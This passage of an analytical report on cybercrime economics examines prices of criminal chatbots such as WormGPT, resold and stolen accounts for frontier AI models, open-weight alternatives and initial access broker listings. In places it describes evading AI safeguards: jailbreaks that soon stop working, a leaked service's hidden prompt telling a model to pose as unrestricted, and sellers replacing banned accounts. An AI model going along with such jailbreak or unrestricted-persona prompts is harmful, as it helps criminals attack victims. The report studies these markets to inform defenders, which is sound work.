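| MessiahGPT | From $8 a month after 50 free questions | A new model trained with no ethical limits | The website was running |

Trellix says it could not verify the technical claims for APEX AI or MessiahGPT. The claim that MessiahGPT's seller trained a model from scratch is hard to believe at $8 a month. Even a $1 million training run would take 125,000 monthly payments to recover. APEX AI's seller was more candid, telling buyers in the advert that the product was "regular artificial intelligence" and that serious work would still require skill. The seller also shared a program that attacks a flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression tool, and said that APEX AI had written it. The seller did not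 include the source code, so buyers had to take this largely on trust.

Unit 42 tested the chatbots in the first two rows. It concludes that WormGPT 4 lets novices launch operations that once required experts, but its evidence is a few scripts, some of which it calls rudimentary. It did not put the same requests to an ordinary model or look for similar scripts online. The test therefore shows that the chatbot could write malicious code, but not how much that adds to what an attacker could already get.

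Rapid7 describes a wider range of prices. At the low end, criminals often use free tools or stolen access to mainstream services. Entry-level memberships start at a few dozen dollars, while systems marketed to professionals can cost thousands. Rapid7 calls these prices "indicative, not definitive", and reported prices can differ even for a single brand. Rapid7 says FraudGPT launched in mid-2023 at a few hundred dollars a month, whereas Lin and colleagues recorded a price of €90.

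### Inside a leaked service

Researchers who buy a chatbot can see only its answers. In 2026 the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University could also examine the source code of one chatbot sold for crime, because it had leaked. Positive Investing's *ИИ в кибербезе*, a December post on the company's investor blog, reports that the service ran an ordinary open-weight model from the French developer Mistral, together with cybersecurity articles from the internet.

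The seller had advertised automatic port scanning, which searches a network for ways in, and malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection. Neither function existed, according to Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a newspaper report on the same research. Hidden instructions told the model to pose as an AI without restrictions, but it retold public articles.

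Of more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 had bought paid access. The paying share was therefore

200 / 4,000 = 5%,

or slightly less, since the number of users was above 4,000. Anyone who treated registrations as customers would have overestimated sales twentyfold. The same caution applies to the 571 subscribers whom Unit 42 counted on WormGPT 4's Telegram channel. If 5% of them paid, the service had fewer than 30 customers. One leak can't establish a typical paying share, but it does show how far an audience can differ from a customer base.

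Sellers asked $60 to $700 for access to comparable services. That range probably includes long-term plans, because CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month. If each of the leaked service's 200 payers had made one payment in that $60 to $700 range, the service would have taken in $12,000 to $140,000 for a model that anyone can download for free.

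### What a higher price buys

A $200 chatbot may cost more than a $10 one because it can do more, because it saves customers trouble, or because customers can't tell the two apart.

The 2023 tests didn't find that better chatbots generally cost more, as they would if capability set the price. Some of the services do work. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that the security company Sophos found that Luciferus, a subscription service, could generate malware. But KawaiiGPT is free and also writes attack scripts, and sellers can't charge a high price for long for something buyers can get free. Capability is a more plausible explanation for the prices of systems that cost thousands of dollars. Rapid7 says the value of these systems depends on the model, the operator's reliability and how well they connect to other criminal tools.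 It doesn't report testing any of them, so this explanation is still a guess.

A chatbot built on a free model can still be worth paying for if it saves time. A fraudster who values an hour at $15 would gain from a $50 monthly subscription if it saved more than three hours and 20 minutes a month. Little of that time could come from skipping installation, since KawaiiGPT often took Unit 42 less than five minutes to set up. More might come from not having to keep a jailbreak working, since forum members complained by late 2024 that most jailbreaks failed within a week. Renewals would be the best sign that customers find a service useful, as they were for booters, but we can't tell how many customers renewed from WormGPT's payment total or the leaked user count.

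Deception could explain the orders that never arrived and the functions that never existed. It works best on beginners, who can't easily judge the code they receive. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers using AI as a label to attract attention, sometimes for familiar products. One advertised an updated copy of Cobalt Strike, a long-established hacking tool, with a link to Claude that mainly made it more convenient to use. Free trials limit this kind of deception. A buyer can get some idea of MessiahGPT's answers from 50 free questions before paying $8. Few of the leaked service's visitors paid, which may mean that most tried it and were not impressed.

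Convenience and deception together explain the prices of ordinary subscriptions better than capability does. A single service can involve both. The leaked chatbot answered its customers' questions, which saved them from looking for the articles, but it misled them about everything else.

### New names for old products

New sellers can be an early sign of uplift, but with criminal chatbots a count of sellers may mostly record publicity.

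Lin and colleagues found that the number of listings rose from two to 12 during July and August 2023, while WormGPT was in the news. Sellers advertised some of the new chatbots by comparing them with WormGPT. EscapeGPT's seller, for example, claimed a lower price and better performance. The 25 listings came from only 11 vendors, one of whom posted 11 of them across two markets. This increase shows that attaching a new name to someone else's model was easy and briefly profitable, but not that attacks had become easier.

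Exits are just as hard to interpret. A count of listings in March 2024 would have shown almost no change, since 24 of the 25 were still up, but only four of the nine services the team had obtained still worked. DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models in January, and the websites behind BadGPT and EscapeGPT had closed. These five included the four services that were best at writing code. Each of the remaining four had produced usable code less than a quarter of the time.

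WormGPT's history would make a count even less reliable. Its creator blamed bad publicity when he closed it. Rapid7 dates the closure to August 2023, but payments reached the chatbot's addresses until 12 September and its shop was still online in June 2024. Unrelated sellers then used the name. In 2026, Trellix found a chatbot called DarkGPT advertised on Russian Telegram channels, two years after the earlier DarkGPT had lost its model, but the two may be unrelated.

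Researchers could identify some returning booters because an old customer login still worked. A chatbot that only forwards questions to another company's model has much less to carry over to a new brand. Its operator can discard a damaged reputation by changing the name and logo, which is why Rapid7 describes most of these brands as disposable. To track the supply of AI services rather than brand names, analysts would have to group the chatbots by operator and underlying model, which the adverts rarely reveal.

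The publicity around each major frontier model release also gives sellers a reason to launch or rename a chatbot, whether or not they use the new model. A burst of new names after a release could therefore be mistaken for uplift when only the advertising has changed.

### The subscription in an attack's budget

A chatbot subscription is usually a small part of the cost of an attack. In the invented phishing campaign, AI reduced the total cost from $1,100 to $855, of which $5 was for writing. If the fraudster spent $50 on a criminal chatbot subscription instead of that $5, the campaign would cost $900. Halving the subscription price would then reduce the total by less than 3%.

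A chatbot's quality matters more than its price. A poor chatbot that saved the fraudster five hours of work instead of ten would add $75 to the cost of the campaign, more than the entire subscription. In the 2023 tests, a customer needed about 1.5 attempts to get one usable program from EscapeGPT and about 20 from XXXGPT. If each attempt took five minutes, that would be about 7.5 minutes of work with EscapeGPT and about 100 minutes with XXXGPT.

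Subscription prices can move in the opposite direction to uplift. If mainstream models became easier to jailbreak, attackers would need criminal chatbots less, so subscription prices should fall even though AI would be helping attackers more. Stronger safeguards on mainstream models could push prices up while making AI less useful to attackers overall. The attackers who gain most from AI may never buy these chatbots, because they use stolen accounts on mainstream services or run an open-weight model themselves.

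## Resold frontier accounts and open-weight models

The difference in cost between a stolen or resold frontier account and a self-hosted open-weight model might show how much attackers value the added capabilities of frontier models. But stolen accounts are cheap for reasons largely unrelated to the models' capabilities, so this comparison can mislead.

### Where resold access comes from

Much of the stolen access starts with an infostealer, a program that copies saved logins from an infected computer. It can take session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a website, and API keys, which let software send requests to a model at the key owner's expense. A CrowdStrike executive quoted in Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) says criminals have traded stolen ChatGPT logins since late 2022.

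Okta, which sells login security, examined a batch of infostealer data that someone gave away on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 machines, 404 of which held a total of 561 session tokens for Anthropic's services. Of those tokens, 164 had not expired. A buyer who paid the same price for every token would therefore pay at least 3.4 times that price for each usable one.

Other resellers exploit free offers. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes a service that collects $100 sign-up credits from Amazon's cloud business and uses them to pass customers' questions to Claude. A configuration error revealed that the service had nearly 900 active users. Some of the demand for cheap access probably comes from people who aren't attacking anyone. Kirk, who works for Okta, thinks it highly probable that users in China are getting around the restrictions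 on American models.

The largest bills come from companies' cloud accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m, Warns Google* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached a total of $1 million at some companies. Some victims had never switched on the AI services the intruders used.

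Resellers pool stolen keys and sell subscriptions to the pool. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a case in which one service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a victim company received a bill of almost $1 million. That bill equals nearly 17,000 monthly payments. Google believes the service runs on stolen keys, according to *LLMjacking* (David, 2026).

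Intruders can also run open-weight models on hijacked computing power. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a group with alleged links to China of doing this inside victims' cloud accounts, where AI developers can't monitor the requests. Theft can therefore lower the cost of using open-weight models as well as frontier accounts.

### What a 97% discount reflects

In September 2026, the Financial Times published an interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group. According to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview, Google's researchers found criminals selling access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97%. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, so a 97% discount would cut that to $6 a month.

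Other reports give smaller discounts. Kirk gives 70% to 90% for some offers, and ReliaQuest, a security company that reviewed criminal forums, found a seller advertising API keys at 80% off. Techzine reports discounts of 40% to 60% in an operation that the security company Pillar Security uncovered in the winter of 2025–26. These are all list prices, and they are hard to compare because, as ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* explains, resellers may charge for a subscription, a number of tokens or a number of requests.

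Theft is the most obvious reason for a discount, since the victim pays for the computing. Sharing an account can also produce a discount, even when the seller has paid full price. Sophos found criminals selling access through shared accounts. If ten customers split a $200 subscription, each can pay $20, a 90% discount.

Buyers also pay less because the account may not last or never arrive at all. Markovic (2026) reports that researchers found more than 100 fake AI subscription sites, some charging up to $2,000 a year (*Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions*).

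Even severe problems of this kind would explain only part of a 97% discount. Suppose that one $6 order in four produces a working account, and that each working account lasts a week. A month of access would then cost

($6 / 0.25) × (30 / 7) = $103,

which is still only about half the legal price. Most of the remaining gap presumably exists because the seller paid little or nothing for the access. A low price on this market therefore doesn't mean that attackers see little value in frontier models.

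Changes in price may be more informative. Google reported in September that average marketplace prices for AI accounts had more than doubled during 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). Kasada, which sells protection against bots, counted an average of 3,845 paid AI accounts sold each day in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a day three months earlier, while supply stayed roughly flat. Rising prices and rising sales together suggest that buyers want more accounts. But the two companies may have watched different markets, and the 640-fold increase in sales is so large that a few bulk buyers could account for much of it. The average price would also rise if sellers started listing more expensive kinds of account.

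### The price of a replacement guarantee

According to Hultquist, some sellers offer "guaranteed access", meaning they replace a banned account at no extra charge. Comparing the prices of listings with and without this guarantee could show how much bans cost attackers, provided the listings come from the same seller and offer the same model, usage limit and length of access.

Suppose a seller charges $20 for a month without the guarantee and $32 with it. The $12 difference is an estimate of the expected cost of bans. If each replacement costs the seller $20, the difference covers

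$12 / $20 = 0.6 bans a month,

or one ban every 50 days. If the developer then got better at detecting misuse and banned accounts after ten days on average, a month of access would need three replacements. The guarantee should then add about $60, even if the price without it stayed at $20.

The estimated number of bans depends on what a replacement account costs the seller, which outsiders rarely know. If replacing a stolen account costs only $5, the same $12 covers 2.4 bans a month. Customers who plan to send obviously malicious requests also have the most reason to buy the guarantee, so its price may overstate how often other customers get banned. The seller also may not honor the guarantee, as one seller of fake Twitter accounts did not.

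AI developers could check the estimate if they could identify a reseller's accounts. They know when they banned each account, so they could compare the actual time to a ban with the time estimated from the price of the guarantee.

### The attacker's four options

The price of a resold account matters only in relation to the alternatives.

| Option | Money cost | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
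| Mainstream account | Full price | The most capable models on general sale | Refusals, monitoring and bans |
| Stolen or resold account | 3% to 60% of the full price in recent reports | The same models under someone else's name | The same safeguards, and access may end without warning |
| Criminal chatbot | Often $15 to $50 a month | Little to set up | Quality is hard to judge |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Computing | Privacy and no bans | Usually less capable, and takes time to run |

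On the forums that ReliaQuest reviewed, criminals seemed to be moving towards unrestricted open-weight models. Many were willing to accept weaker performance for reliability and control.

Open-weight models are free to download, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that users pay for computing, engineering, maintenance and checking the results instead of paying the developer's fees. A cheap model that produces more false leads can cost more overall, so the paper recommends comparing models by the total cost of reaching the same quality.

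Safeguards also complicate the comparison. Some AI companies give vetted security teams accounts with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks. ReliaQuest found a seller who advertised such accounts at $140 and gradually raised the price to $600, citing high demand. One forum user argued that these accounts were the only stable option, even though a newer model was smarter, because a model is useless to an attacker who can't get past its restrictions. ReliaQuest could not fully verify the seller's claims, and the price comes from a single vendor. Still, comparing the prices of vetted and ordinary accounts for the same model could separate the value of fewer restrictions from the value of a more capable model.

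### What the frontier premium measures

The frontier premium is the extra cost of using a frontier model instead of an open-weight one:

frontier premium = full cost of frontier access − full cost of the open-weight option.

The premium is the difference in full cost between frontier access and an open-weight model, counting payments, the attacker's time and expected losses from bans. An attacker who chooses frontier access must value its extra capability and convenience at the premium or more, and one who chooses the open model must value them at the premium or less. A buyer who is indifferent between the two values them at almost exactly the premium.

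In this invented example, frontier access costs $50 a month and an open-weight model costs $30, so the premium is $20. Savings are measured per month, compared with working without AI.

| Attacker | Saving with open model | Saving with frontier model | Extra saving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intruder | $300 | $800 | $500 | Frontier |
| Phisher | $300 | $320 | $20 | Either |
| Spammer | $200 | $205 | $5 | Open |

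After paying for the models, the three attackers gain $750, $270 and $170 a month, for a total uplift of $1,190. The $20 premium is almost useless for estimating this total because it leaves out what the open model already saves all three, and most of what the intruder gains from the frontier model.

The total also can't be divided neatly between the two kinds of model. If frontier models disappeared, the intruder would switch to the open model and gain $270 instead of $750, so total uplift would fall by $480. If open models disappeared instead, the spammer would switch to frontier access and gain $155 instead of $170, so total uplift would fall by only $15. These losses add up to $495, far less than the $1,190 total, because each kind of model can largely replace the other. Market prices could at best show how much the frontier model adds when the open one is already available.

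The premium may even be negative. A stolen account at $6 a month could easily cost less than the computing and time needed to run an open-weight model. Attackers who still chose the open model would show that they value privacy and reliability more than the frontier model's extra capability. If many customers are programmers who want cheap access to Claude, their demand, rather than attackers' demand, could set the price that attackers pay.

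### Testing the premium when open models catch up

If attackers pay the premium for capability, it should shrink when an open-weight model catches up. Kommersant reports that researchers at Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on cyber tasks after 5–13 months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in 2026, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks.

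The lag can be much larger for particular skills. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, scored 32% on a test of developing exploits for 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The previous best open model had scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

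A test's rules can also exaggerate how far open models lag behind closed ones. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a study of defensive security work, several open models reached the step limit before finishing. With a higher limit, the best of them matched the best closed models, and one did so at a small fraction of the cost. Attackers can also let a cheap model run for longer.

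Researchers could test the premium by recording it for several months before and after the release of an open model that catches up on tasks attackers care about. They would have to compare that model with the best closed model available at the time, since a subscription usually includes new models as they appear. By the time GLM-5.2 matched the February model, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, one of two closed models that showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen, so a buyer who wanted the best performance still had a reason to pay for frontier access.

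The premium may also take months to respond to a new model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between two models' release dates from the time people take to switch. Attackers have to hear about the new model, adapt their tools and decide whether to trust it.

Prices for stolen video-streaming accounts would be a useful comparison for prices of stolen AI accounts. Infostealers collect both kinds of login, so a glut of stolen data should lower both prices, while a better open-weight language model should lower only the price of AI accounts. Researchers would also need the dates of large waves of bans, because bans could lower what buyers will pay for an AI account even if the models haven't changed.

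So far, the evidence doesn't show the predicted fall. Google found that account prices had more than doubled in 2026, the same year AISI reported a shorter lag. This doesn't refute the prediction, because Google tracked account prices, not the premium over an open model. A lag in months is also a poor guide to the difference in value, because being five months behind matters more after a large jump in capability than after a small one.

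The premium can shrink even as AI becomes more useful to attackers. In the invented example, if the open model improved enough to save the intruder $800, the intruder would switch to it and keep another $20 a month. Demand for frontier access would fall, and so would the premium, but total uplift would rise. Refusals and bans on frontier models would also protect fewer victims, because more attackers could do the same work without those models.

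### Cheaper AI at the same subscription price

Legal AI prices are falling quickly too. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A resold subscription can hide this fall. Suppose it costs $60 a month throughout the year and always includes the same dollar amount of computing at official prices. By the end of the year it would buy 13 times as much work of a given quality, so its quality-adjusted price would have fallen to

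$60 / 13 = $4.62,

a drop of 92%. If the subscription price doubled to $120 over the same year, the quality-adjusted price would still fall by 85%. The price increases that Google reported could therefore accompany a large fall in what attackers pay for a given amount of AI work.

Attackers who need more of that work benefit more. The invented phishing campaign would save less than $5, since that is all it spends on writing. An intruder whose AI agents use $1,000 of computing per break-in would save $923 if the same work became 13 times cheaper. Benchmark scores may overstate the improvement for crime, since a model that gets better at science questions doesn't necessarily write a more convincing scam.

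The open-weight option needs the same adjustment. If the cost of equally good work falls from $50 to $10 with a frontier account and from $30 to $6 with an open model, the premium shrinks from $20 to $4, even though the work still costs two-thirds more with a frontier account. Researchers should report the premium as a percentage as well as in dollars, or they could mistake a general fall in AI prices for a sign that open models are catching up.

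## The price of access to company networks

At least one security company has cited the falling price of access to company networks as evidence that AI makes attacks cheaper. The average price reportedly fell by 69% in three years. The dates of the price data and the selection of listings in the average both weaken the claim.

### What a broker sells

An initial access broker usually sells a working login to a company's network. Many of these logins are for remote desktop, which lets someone control an office computer from elsewhere, or for a VPN, which connects an outside computer to the office network. The buyer still has to explore the network, steal or encrypt the company's data, and demand payment.

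Brokers avoid naming the victim company, since it might see the advert and shut them out. They give its country, industry and revenue instead, along with the type of access and sometimes the antivirus software. In one advert from Cyberint's *Initial Access Brokers Report* (2025), a security company's survey of four forums, a broker asks $1,200 for an ordinary user's account at an American corporation.

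Privilege, meaning what the account allows its user to do, has a large effect on price. An administrator's account for a whole network cost 85% more than the average listing, according to Cyberint's *Initial Access Brokers Report* (2024). The victim's revenue also affects price, because larger companies can pay larger ransoms. Abnormal AI's *The Price of Secrets* (2024) ranks revenue among the three main influences, along with the type of access and the country.

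There is less evidence on how a victim's country and industry affect the price. Flare's *Initial Access Brokers, Russian Hacking Forums, and the Underground Corporate Access Economy* (2023) examined 72 auctions on one forum and, after removing outliers, found almost no difference in price between American and other victims. Access to manufacturers averaged slightly over $2,000 and access to retailers slightly under $750, but each industry's average could rest on as few as four listings.

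A broker can also sell a login to one buyer or to several. Ransomware Tracker's *Ransomware Initial Access Brokers*, an anonymous web page, describes shared access as cheaper because another intruder may alert the victim. That is plausible, but none of the price averages discussed below separates the two kinds of sale.

Many sales are auctions with a starting price and a higher "buy-now" price at which a buyer can end the bidding immediately. If an auction starts at $500 and has a buy-now price of $1,500, two researchers could record asking prices for it that differ threefold. Flare averaged buy-now prices, while Rapid7 averaged "base prices", which are probably starting prices.

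### Tracing the 69% fall

The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in the first quarter of 2023 to $439 in the first quarter of 2026. These figures first appeared in Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments, but it got these prices from another company, Darkweb IQ.

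Darkweb IQ blamed an oversupply of cheap access of limited use on "industrialized access pipelines", AI-assisted tools and a glut of infostealer logs (batches of stolen data). Proven access with high privileges still sold at a premium.

The *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in August by Flashpoint, another security company, gives the same two prices but explains the fall differently. In the first half of 2026, Flashpoint saw criminals release agentic systems (AI that carries out a series of steps with little supervision) to automate break-ins. It attributes the whole 69% fall to the resulting oversupply of tools.

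Most of the fall in price came too early to fit the half-year that Flashpoint was describing. *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* (Chapman, 2026), which summarises the Chainalysis findings, gives an average of $671 for 2025. That is $756 below the earlier $1,427, or 77% of the total drop. The price had reached $439 by 26 February, eight weeks into the half-year, when *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks* (Bashir, 2026) covered the Chainalysis report. Tools released in January and February could explain at most the other $232, and less if prices had kept falling during 2025.

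Flashpoint also lists Chainalysis's ransom figures for all of 2025 among its results for the first half of 2026, and gives two different victim totals, 6,256 and 5,410, for those six months. Flashpoint appears to have attached a new explanation to an old number, although the agentic systems may well exist.

Earlier AI tools could still have contributed, as Darkweb IQ suggests. The series starts weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it can't show whether prices were already falling before such tools were common. Older studies don't show this either. Dark Reading's *Average Cost to Buy Access to a Compromised Company* reports that the security company KELA found a typical price of $1,000, while Newsbytes.PH reports that another company, IntSights, found a median of $3,000.

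### How an average moves without a price change

Rapid7's figures show an increase instead. Rapid7 (2025) reported an average price of just over $2,700, with nearly 40% of offers between $500 and $1,000. The data came from three forums in the second half of 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) gives an average of $113,275 for the second half of 2025, about 42 times as much. By then Rapid7 had added two forums, DarkForums and RAMP, which supplied 429 of the 530 sale threads.

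An invented set of ten listings shows how this can happen. The asking prices are $300, $400, $500, $600, $800, $1,000, $1,200, $1,500, $2,700 and $5,000. The mean is $1,400, which is their total divided by ten, and the median is $900, which is halfway between the two middle prices.

| What changes | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,400 | $900 |
| The $5,000 seller asks for $1 million instead | $100,900 | $900 |
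| The two most expensive listings move to private chats | $788 | $700 |
| Ten new listings appear at $200 each | $800 | $250 |
| The two most expensive leave and ten appear at $200 | $461 | $200 |
| Every seller halves the price | $700 | $450 |

One extreme advert can raise the mean 72-fold without affecting the median. When the most expensive listings disappear and cheap ones are added, the mean falls by 67%, almost as much as in the Darkweb IQ series, even though no seller has changed a price. The median also drops when the mix of listings changes, so it only partly solves the problem.

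Rapid7's jump, like the million-dollar listing, may not reflect typical prices. RAMP's average was almost $6,400, while the 221 DarkForums threads must have averaged roughly $260,000 each to produce the overall figure, if every thread included a price and counted equally. DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* (2026) attributes the jump to a small number of very large listings and notes that typical access still costs hundreds to a few thousand dollars. These were also asking prices, and a seller can ask for $1 million without finding a buyer.

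Comparing the same forums over time is also inconclusive. The average price rose sixfold on Exploit and halved on BreachForums, and XSS went from almost 200 threads to about 20, too few for Rapid7 to analyse. A few sellers can also dominate a forum. Two accounts posted 79% of the RAMP threads, so a change in their stock would look like a change in the market.

The 72 auctions in Flare's sample averaged $4,699. One $120,000 listing accounts for 35% of their combined value, and without it the average is about $3,075. Removing all the outliers lowers the average to $1,328.

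Cyberint first reported that the average price fell between 2023 and 2024, then that it rose slightly. In August 2024, it put the average at $3,066 for 2023 and $1,295 for the first half of 2024, a drop of 58%. Eight months later, it put the average at $1,979 for 2023 and $2,047 for all of 2024, a rise of 3%. Cyberint had presumably added or reclassified listings, since the 2023 figure also changed. In August 2026, DarkOwl still gave the earlier figure of $1,295 as the 2024 average.

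The revised figures also show that the mean price rose while the median fell. Listings under $1,000 rose from 41% to 58% of the total, so the median must have dropped below its 2023 level of $1,000. Listings at $10,000 or more rose from 4% to 7%, which pulled the mean up.

Private sales make the mix harder to track. Group-IB (2026) found that public adverts for access fell by 27% in 2025 as the most valuable logins moved to private channels, then rose by 44% in the first quarter of 2026. Darkweb IQ counts private offers, so its average may avoid this problem. But Chainalysis doesn't specify which listings went into the price series, or whether the prices are asking prices or sale prices.

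### Rival explanations

AI could lower a broker's costs by finding weak systems, writing code to exploit software flaws, or sorting stolen logins. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) counted 146 serious flaws that were disclosed and exploited within 2025, up from 71 the year before. But attackers got in through software flaws in only 25% of the break-ins that Rapid7 investigated in 2025. In another 44%, they used valid accounts with missing or weak multi-factor authentication, which requires a check beyond the password, such as a code on a phone. Rapid7 thinks AI mainly speeds up existing methods, but it doesn't estimate how much cheaper AI makes them.

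Infostealers are one possible explanation that doesn't involve AI. Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023), in *Malware Finances and Operations*, examined logs that criminals had shared on forums. They found access to the same victims on sale at Genesis Market, a shop for stolen logins, where the median price was $5. Flare thinks it highly likely that many brokers get their access from such logs. Suppose a broker pays $5 a log and one log in 100 contains a working company login. Each working login then costs the broker an average of $500. If one log in 50 contains one, the average falls to $250, even though the price of a log is the same.

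The number of stolen logins has grown sharply. DarkOwl cites KELA's count of 2.86 billion in circulation during 2025 and Flashpoint's finding that thefts in the first half of 2025 were 800% above the previous six months. Prices for individual logins have changed much less. IBM's *Cloud threat report* put the average price of a stolen cloud login at $11.74 in 2022 and $10.23 in 2024, a fall of 13%. If logs caused most of the 69% fall in the price of network access, they probably did so by making company logins easier to find rather than by getting cheaper. A model could help with that search, but so could a simple program that looks for company VPN addresses.

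The average price could also have fallen because the access on sale was of lower quality. Darkweb IQ describes much of the new supply as "operationally constrained", and Cyberint found that companies with $5 million to $50 million in revenue rose from 53% of listings in 2023 to 60.5% in 2024. The 69% fall to $439 could therefore reflect a larger share of ordinary accounts at small firms, rather than lower prices for administrator accounts at large ones. A quality-adjusted regression, which compares listings with similar features, could separate the change in quality from the change in price, but it would need data on individual listings.

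Buyers may also have less reason to pay. The share of victims who paid a ransom was 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and Chainalysis puts it at 28% for 2025. Total ransom payments fell by 8% that year, to $820 million, while the number of victims that attackers claimed rose by 50%. Income per claimed victim therefore fell by about

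1 − 0.92 / 1.50 = 39%.

Counts of claimed victims are unreliable because some groups repost old victims or invent new ones. Income figures are also disputed. TechRadar's *Ransomware groups grow revenue by almost 40% in Q1 2026* (2026) reports Rapid7's estimate that ransomware groups made $529.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, almost 40% more than a year earlier. That is 65% of Chainalysis's total for all of 2025.

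Demand for access brokers can fall even if attacks don't. The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, has about 14,700 hacked firewalls, which Group-IB reports it makes available to affiliates. It also has 969 tested VPN logins, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026). Affiliates who can use these have little need to buy access elsewhere.

### Adding quantities

If sales rose while the price fell, growing supply is the likelier cause, as in the four supply and demand cases. Chainalysis also published Darkweb IQ's monthly counts of private offers, which measure how much was for sale. Brokers made 8,873 private offers in 2025. Offers from January to November rose by about 63%, from roughly 5,050 in 2024 (calculated from the yearly changes published with the counts) to 8,232 in 2025.

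The stated 76% drop for December implies about 2,700 offers in December 2024, nearly four times as many as in any other month of that year. Either someone put a very large batch on sale that month or the percentage is wrong. Including December cuts the year's growth from 63% to 15%.

Brokers made 675 private offers in January 2026, the only month of that year in the table, compared with a monthly average of 739 in 2025. The last part of the price fall may therefore be due more to weaker demand or poorer access than to greater supply, although the increase in public sales that Group-IB reported suggests otherwise.

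Not every offer leads to a sale, so payments are a better measure of how much brokers sell. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million in cryptocurrency to brokers in 2025, roughly the same as in 2024. If buyers paid less on average for each access while total spending stayed the same, they must have bought more. Chainalysis gives no price for 2024, but if the average fell from a hypothetical $1,000 that year to $671 in 2025, purchases would have risen from 14,000 to about 20,900, or by 49%.

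The payments and the offers are hard to reconcile. If all 8,873 private offers had sold at $671, brokers would have received about $6 million, less than half of the traced total. Public sales and a few expensive deals could make up the difference. Brokers also often buy from one another, so the same access can generate several payments. Chapman notes that traced payments rose from about $1 million in 2020 to $14 million, but some of that increase may reflect Chainalysis identifying more of the brokers' accounts rather than growth in sales.

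Chainalysis also found that spikes in payments to brokers typically come about 30 days before increases in ransom payments. It took the 25% of days in 2025 with the largest broker payments and compared the 30 days after each with an average day that year. Ransom payments rose above normal almost immediately, and the number of American victims listed on ransomware groups' websites rose after a lull of about ten days. The 30 days seem to be the length of the period examined rather than the delay. A buyer could not break in, negotiate and get paid almost immediately, so some of the link probably comes from busy periods in which both kinds of payment increase. Broker payments may still be a useful warning of attacks, but they don't show whether anyone used AI.

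Cheaper access has saved ransomware groups little compared with what they earn. The $14 million of purchases would have cost about $30 million at the early 2023 price. Even if ransomware groups made all of them, they saved $16 million, or 2% of their $820 million income. The saving could matter more to a newcomer choosing between buying access and breaking in with AI help, which took an average of about 12 hours in the trial by Yu and colleagues. Buying access at $1,427 was cheaper only for someone whose time was worth more than $119 an hour, but at $439 that threshold falls to $37.

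The Darkweb IQ series suggests that the average price of access fell a lot between early 2023 and early 2026, with most of the fall before 2026. The offers and payments suggest that this was largely because supply grew, at least until late 2025. They don't distinguish the effect of AI from that of stolen logins, because both would increase supply. A better test would compare the prices of access gained through software flaws and access from infostealer logs, for victims and privileges that were similar. If AI-written exploits were lowering prices, access gained through flaws should have become cheaper relative to access from logs.

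## Criminal forums since ChatGPT: skills, tools and earnings

Prices for network access can't show whether AI or stolen logins did more to make break-ins cheaper. Posts on criminal forums are more direct evidence of AI's effects, because members tell one another which tools save them time and whether they can still sell their work. In the most extensive study of these conversations, Hughes and colleagues searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and found that AI mainly helps people who can already program. In 2026, many forum members complained that prices for software work were falling.

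### How the researchers read the forums

The team searched for product names, such as Claude and Copilot, and for broader terms, such as "model" and "prompt". They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. They analysed these threads with software and read samples themselves.

A topic model, which groups texts that use similar language, sorted the threads into 122 topics. Eleven of these concerned AI, and the researchers never counted more than 100 threads a month in them. The true number of AI threads was probably higher, because the model failed to place 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI in any topic.

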